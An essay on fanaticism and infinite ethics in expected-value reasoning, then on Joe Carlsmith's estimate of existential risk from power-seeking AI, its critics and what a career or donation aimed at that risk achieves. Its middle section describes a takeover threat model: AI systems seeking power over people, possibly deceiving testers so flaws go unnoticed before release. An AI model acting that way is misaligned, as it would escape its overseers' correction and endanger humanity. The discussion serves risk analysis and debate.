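Wilkinson argues that anyone who denies fanaticism must give up either transitivity or a weak principle about trading probability for value. Wilkinson adds that their judgments will be either inconsistent between pairs of lotteries with the same structure or absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability.

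These are arguments for accepting fanaticism, which many people find unbearable, and not only because it asks too much. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a reply to its defenders, distinguishes theories that demand enormous sacrifices only when the payoff is likely from fanatical ones, which demand them even when the payoff almost certainly won't come.

Accepting it also brings back the kind of inconsistency it was supposed to avoid. In the St. Petersburg game, you flip a coin until it lands tails. The game saves two lives if that happens on the first flip, four if it happens on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible results adds one life to the expected number saved, so the expected number is infinite. Someone who values lives in proportion to their number should prefer the game to saving any finite number for certain. But every result of the game is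 a finite number, so they will want to trade whatever they win for another play. One reader of *Why I'm a fanatic*, a defense of the view on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that the usual reasons for accepting independence apply equally to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, and that the axioms then imply a bounded utility function.

In the most recent attempt to settle the dispute, *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) regards gambles like the St. Petersburg game as a compelling argument against fanaticism, but argues that trying to avoid fanaticism in every case leads almost inevitably to circular preferences. He concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite. On this view, Carlsmith could take the 1% chance and refuse red without first finding the exact line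 between them, but he would still have to decide which of the permitted attitudes to have.

### Where the train runs out of track

Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept fanaticism and press red. One of them, a utilitarian at the time, interrupted an objection to say that he accepted every counterintuitive implication of his view. Carlsmith answers that such a person has no rule to follow when the stakes are infinite. If one red button might create an eternal heaven and another might create the eternal lizard, both have infinite expected utility, so expected utility can't rank them.

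Nor is it easy to find a better way of ranking infinite worlds. Carlsmith gives an example with an endless line of people, each of whom has a welfare of 1 or 0:

World 1: 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, …

World 2: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

World 2 seems better than World 1 because it is better for the third person, the seventh, the eleventh and infinitely many others, and worse for nobody. But both worlds contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so you can pair every person in World 1 with a person in World 2 who is exactly as well off. If it doesn't matter which people have the good lives, the two worlds are equally good. World 2 can't be both better than World 1 and equally good, so we must reject at least one very plausible principle.

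Carlsmith said in an interview, *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023), that a bounded utility function doesn't remove this contradiction. A bound prevents infinite expected utilities, but you still need to know which of two infinite worlds is better before you can assign them utilities.

In *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith uses these problems to question longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. He borrows an image from Ajeya Cotra, then a fellow researcher at Open Philanthropy, who compared following philosophical arguments to riding a train to "crazy town". Some people get off before longtermism because they find it too strange, while longtermists stay on. Carlsmith argues that the train goes further. The simplest defense of longtermism is that the future could contain an astronomical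 number of people, so even a small improvement in their prospects outweighs large benefits today. By the same reasoning, a small chance of helping infinitely many people outweighs anything that could happen to a finite number. This leads to projects such as converting people to whichever religion promises the largest heaven, and eventually the reasoning stops giving any guidance.

Once the argument had taken Cotra to a stop where she was uncomfortable, she had more sympathy for people who had got off one stop earlier. Longtermism is harder to present as simply the conclusion of rigorous reasoning when the same reasoning leads past it, though this doesn't show that longtermism is false.

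Carlsmith uses the image with some reluctance. He told Wiblin and colleagues that calling the ideas "crazy" prejudges them, and that "train" wrongly suggests a single line with stops in a fixed order, where everyone has to get off somewhere. He prefers the image of a wilderness, because you can explore a strange idea without adopting it.

### Thinking far and acting slowly

His practical advice depends on that freedom. In the conclusion of *A Stranger Priority?*, he says people should put serious effort into following strange arguments as far as they go, but be more cautious about acting on them when the stakes are high. They should be especially careful if a conclusion goes against common-sense values, or if the argument for it seems clever but brittle. He would be nervous about someone who quit a job reducing biological risks to help humanity break out of a computer simulation. He had long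 been interested in the argument that we live in a simulation, but he didn't trust his judgment of it until he had written a paper on it. He still doesn't know what follows from it in practice.

Carlsmith thinks most of these questions can wait for people better able to answer them. He calls this view "wisdom longtermism". Its priority is to reach a much wiser and more capable civilization, which could work out what matters and act on it. "Welfare longtermism" concerns the well-being of the very large but finite number of people who might live in the future. Both give reasons to prevent human extinction, but beyond that they can favor different risks. Carlsmith compares one galaxy for certain with a 0.00001% chance of a billion galaxies. If every galaxy adds the same amount of welfare, the gamble has an expected value of a hundred galaxies. But a civilization may not need a billion galaxies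 to become wise, so a wisdom longtermist may prefer the certain one.

Wisdom longtermism also suggests a reason to press blue. In Carlsmith's example, the blue utopia is sure to remain finite. Outside the example, nobody could be sure of that. A flourishing civilization would have trillions of years to study physics, and its chance of discovering how to do infinite good would seem far higher than one in Graham's number. So even a person who cared only about infinite outcomes might choose the certain utopia.

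Carlsmith doesn't claim to have proved that this is the best policy. A proof would need a way to compare gambles with infinite outcomes, which he hopes the wiser civilization will supply. He also notices that the policy looks good on ordinary finite grounds, and wonders in passing whether it looks suspiciously good.

He concedes that caution has dangers. People who wait until a strange conclusion feels convincing may act far too late, and sometimes the right action is neither intuitive nor attractive from other points of view. We may also have no wiser descendants to take over the problem, particularly if we live in a simulation or if most civilizations like ours die out before they mature. Even if humanity survives, the future won't necessarily be wise. In the interview he said that wisdom longtermism was "not perfectly safe", and that people who reached a wiser future might discover they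 should have been doing something else.

This approach is closer to case-by-case judgment than to a principle, and Carlsmith says he has no universal prescription. His main tests are whether a conclusion also makes sense on other views and whether the person is truly convinced of it, and neither test has a threshold. Many people find the 1% chance of saving a thousand lives counterintuitive, but he accepts it because he has worked through the arguments and they convince him. Someone who had studied the case for red just as carefully might find it convincing. Carlsmith couldn't prove that person wrong with his tests, though he could point out that they were giving up a utopia because of a calculation that values heaven and the lizard equally.

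## A career or donation aimed at AI risk

Someone who works on AI risk, or funds such work, gives up more reliable ways of doing good for a chance to help prevent a catastrophe. How good a choice this is depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is and how much one person's work or donation changes that probability. Carlsmith's report of April 2021 estimates only the probability of the catastrophe. It leaves open what anyone can do to lower that probability, and how such work compares with work on other problems.

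### Six premises and about 5%

The report is about AI systems that seek power over people because something is wrong with their objectives. Carlsmith means systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over humans. His argument for a catastrophe by 2070 has six premises, and he gives each a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true.

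| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
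| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the product most. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But developers only need a system that doesn't seek power in the situations it meets, and he thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release unless the systems were deceiving people. As for the fifth premise, a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the end of human control, and people might still contain the problem.

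He called the estimate unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He also noted that he talked about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about it, which could have distorted his judgment in ways that are hard to correct.

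### Objections from both sides

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought the figure "much too low". A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that 5% implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too high to that reader.

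Some of the disagreement is about the method. Yudkowsky uses "multiple stage fallacy" to mean splitting an event into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them into a small number. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so every extra step lowers the product. They may also fail to properly imagine a world where the earlier steps have already happened. Small errors compound quickly. The product should have been about 12% if each of Carlsmith's first five figures was ten percentage points too low, and about 2% if each was ten points too high.

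Carlsmith agreed that these biases were possible, but replied that a shorter argument can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some events do require many conditions. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. As he admitted, this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli suggested asking how likely humanity is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, as well as how likely it is to avoid catastrophe. He thought Carlsmith's framing might bias readers toward low estimates. Soares had a similar concern, that there may be many separate routes to catastrophe and only a few ways to avoid them all. This objection seems fair because Carlsmith's premises leave out some routes, but it doesn't tell us how much to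 raise his estimate of the risk.

Others got lower numbers. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later revised to about 4%. He was more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies, but considered the difference tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. The philosopher David Thorstad once estimated the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. He has since said that even that is too high, and he doubts that anyone can estimate the risk usefully.

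### Why the estimate rose

The note that Carlsmith added to the report in May 2022 puts the risk above 10% without explaining the change. His explanation came a year later in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). There, Carlsmith pointed out that he had put 65% on the relevant systems being built by 2070. An overall risk of 5% therefore implied a risk of only about 8% once they existed:

0.05 / 0.65 ≈ 0.08

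Carlsmith tried to imagine facing machines that were better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, and realized that he would be scared enough to put the risk above 8%. If he still put a 65% chance on such systems being built, an overall risk above 10% implies a risk above about 15% once they exist.

This argument relies on how he expected to feel, and feelings can mislead. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but that is no reason to raise their estimate now. Carlsmith accepts this, but he generally trusts his future self more about AI because that self will have seen much more evidence. He also thinks his gut reactions had lagged behind his beliefs. For example, he had expected language models to improve quickly and was still surprised when he used a new one.

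The size of the change bothered him too. A person whose probabilities are consistent should never think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will double, but his estimate more than doubled soon after he published the report. He wasn't sure he had seen enough new evidence to justify this, and concluded that the old number may have been wrong.

When Carlsmith explained his move to Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote that the technology such companies were building had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He gave no date, so this can't be compared exactly with the earlier estimates for 2070. CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI “could kill all humans”* (2026) that another Anthropic researcher put the probability of AI killing all humans above 10%. Their agreement is weak evidence, given Carlsmith's warning about whom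 he talks to.

### From the overall risk to one career

A double-digit risk would be a good reason for somebody to work on the problem, but one person can't work out from it how much they would achieve. Calculations of the benefits of such work are often for a whole group. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) discusses Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. That is the benefit from all the mathematicians involved, and each would account for only part of it.

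An invented example shows how large that part might be. Suppose 10,000 people spend their careers on AI risk and together lower the overall risk from 10% to 9%. If their work never causes a catastrophe, there are three possibilities:

- There is a 90% chance that no catastrophe would have happened anyway.
- There is a 9% chance that a catastrophe happens despite their work.
- There is a 1% chance that they prevent one.

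So all 10,000 careers together have a 99% chance of making no difference to whether the catastrophe happens. The average difference made by one career is a reduction of one in a million, which is about the chance of getting twenty heads in a row. With eight billion people alive, this is worth

(0.01 / 10,000) × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 lives

in expectation.

Carlsmith's asteroid example, in which a whole community's work has a 95% chance of being irrelevant, has the same structure. The chance of saving the planet is lower than the remaining 5%, because the asteroid might hit despite their efforts. If they had a one-in-five chance of deflecting it, their chance of saving the planet would be 1%, as in the invented example. Carlsmith supposes that the numbers still favor joining the effort. He doesn't say how low the overall risk can be before a career spent reducing it stops being worthwhile.

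The 8,000 lives should be compared with what else the person could achieve. If they instead gave $5,000 a year for forty years to a charity that saves one life for every $5,000, they would almost certainly save forty lives. Someone who values every life equally and maximizes expected utility should then choose the AI career if it lowers the overall risk by more than one in 200 million. The average career in the example lowers it by 200 times that much.

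The next person may add more or less than the average, though. The first people to join an effort usually take the most useful jobs, so the next person will probably add less. For example, if the total reduction grew with the square root of the number of people, the 10,000th person would add half the average, or about 4,000 lives. A person may also take a job that somebody almost as good would otherwise have done. But someone with rare skills could add far more.

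Work on AI risk can also make things worse. Carlsmith considered this when he joined Anthropic, because a company that builds advanced AI may speed up the race toward dangerous systems even if it cares about safety. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, but he was less sure than he wanted to be. He also thought the company had a serious chance of causing or contributing to human extinction. Suppose the average career has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit then falls from 8,000 lives to 1,600. If the chances were equal, the expected benefit would be zero, however high the overall risk.

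He didn't justify the move with a calculation like this. He said helping to design Claude's character suited his background and might be the best way for him to contribute. He also wanted direct experience of how companies develop AI, and he was prepared to leave if he decided joining had been a mistake.

### The same sum for a donation

The effect of a donation is equally uncertain. If donors spend $5 billion on AI risk and together lower it by one percentage point, a gift of $5,000 is a millionth of the total. On average, it lowers the risk by one in 100 million, which saves 80 lives in expectation. But nobody knows that $5 billion would achieve this much. If it lowered the risk by only 0.001 percentage points, the same gift would save 0.08 lives in expectation.

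| Total reduction in risk from $5 billion | Expected lives saved by an average $5,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 80 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 8 |
| 0.0125 percentage points | 1 |
| 0.001 percentage points | 0.08 |

If $5,000 could save one life for certain elsewhere, the AI donation would be better only if the total reduction in risk was more than 0.0125 points. Whether the overall risk is 5% or 10% matters much less here than how much the money can reduce it. Doubling the risk might double the benefit, but plausible estimates of the spending's effect could easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

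The overall risk still limits how many lives a career or donation can be expected to save. If Thorstad's figure of one in five million were right, removing the entire risk would save only 1,600 lives in expectation. Divided among 10,000 careers, that is less than a fifth of a life each.

All these sums assume that the catastrophe would kill everyone alive today. Carlsmith's definition also includes cases where humanity permanently loses power without everyone dying, so the figures may be too high for his kind of catastrophe. They leave out everyone who would have lived later, which could make them far too low.

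The alternative use of the money is easier to picture. Carlsmith remembers a dinner at which colleagues from Open Philanthropy were discussing a global health grant. The decision weighed on them because real children would live or die. It reminded him of "where every dollar that went to my work wasn't going".

### Is this Pascal's mugging?

*A Stranger Priority?* reports that in 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews accused people who focus on existential risk of falling for a Pascal's mugging. The charge is most worrying when the payoff includes the astronomical number of people who might live in the future. Suppose, for illustration, that preventing a catastrophe would secure 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk by one in a trillion would then be worth 10,000 lives in expectation. If someone doubts that they could lower the risk by even that much, an advocate can propose a larger future, just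 as the mugger can offer Pascal more happy days.

If only people alive today count, the payoff can't grow in this way. It is capped at eight billion lives, so lowering the risk by less than one in eight billion is never worth as much as saving one life for certain. If a donation would reduce AI risk by a small enough amount, a donor who wants to maximize expected lives saved should buy bednets instead.

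Matthews could reply that the true number might well be that small. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) objects to how casually he illustrated this, with figures such as 10⁻⁶⁶ for the effect of a donation. The essay puts the chance of winning the Powerball lottery at about 10⁻⁸, which would make 10⁻⁶⁶ a hundred times smaller than the chance of winning eight times in a row. Anyone who gives a probability that low is extremely confident that the donation won't matter, though the number can look modest. The objection works well against 10⁻⁶⁶, but it doesn't show that one in a million is right. That figure is an average share, so it is only as reliable as the guess about what the whole group achieves.

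In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give two replies to the general worry. They consider it one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail, but say the drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism might be too great. They also suggest that the probabilities may not be small enough to be a problem, especially for a society deciding how to spend its resources.

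A society would have a larger chance of preventing extinction than one person would. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligent AI. The risk of extinction is 50% or 60% if one of them rushes ahead, depending on which, and 10% if neither does. He made up these figures to explain the countries' incentives, but with figures like these, an agreement to slow down would lower the risk by at least 40 percentage points, which is too much to count as Pascalian. A person whose whole career made the agreement more likely by one in 100,000 would lower the risk by only about four in a million.

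In a footnote to *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith says he finds the appeal to society unsatisfying. One reason is that effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, often focus on individual decisions in other contexts. They advise people on their own careers and money, so it seems convenient to switch to society when an individual's chances look too small. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* itself extends its argument to individual donors and people choosing a career.

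The appeal to society is also hard to reconcile with Carlsmith's view that a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives is worth taking even for someone acting alone. A person who accepts that view can't easily argue that a one-in-a-million chance becomes reasonable because 9,999 other people are taking it too. They could still use the group effort as evidence about the odds, since it is easier to estimate what a large effort will achieve than what one member will add.

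His other reason is that nobody has a principled way to tell which probabilities are too small, so calling these large enough looks defensive. Greaves and MacAskill could answer that a probability is "problematically small" if it would count as too small under a good theory, yet to be found, that supports wearing a seat belt and rules out fanaticism. Carlsmith replies that we don't know whether such a theory exists, and he suspects that any cutoff in it would be arbitrary.

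Carlsmith's claim that a 1% probability isn't Pascalian applies to the 10,000 people in the invented example if they decide as a group. It doesn't settle whether the probability is Pascalian for one of them deciding alone, because that person's chance of making the difference is 10,000 times smaller.
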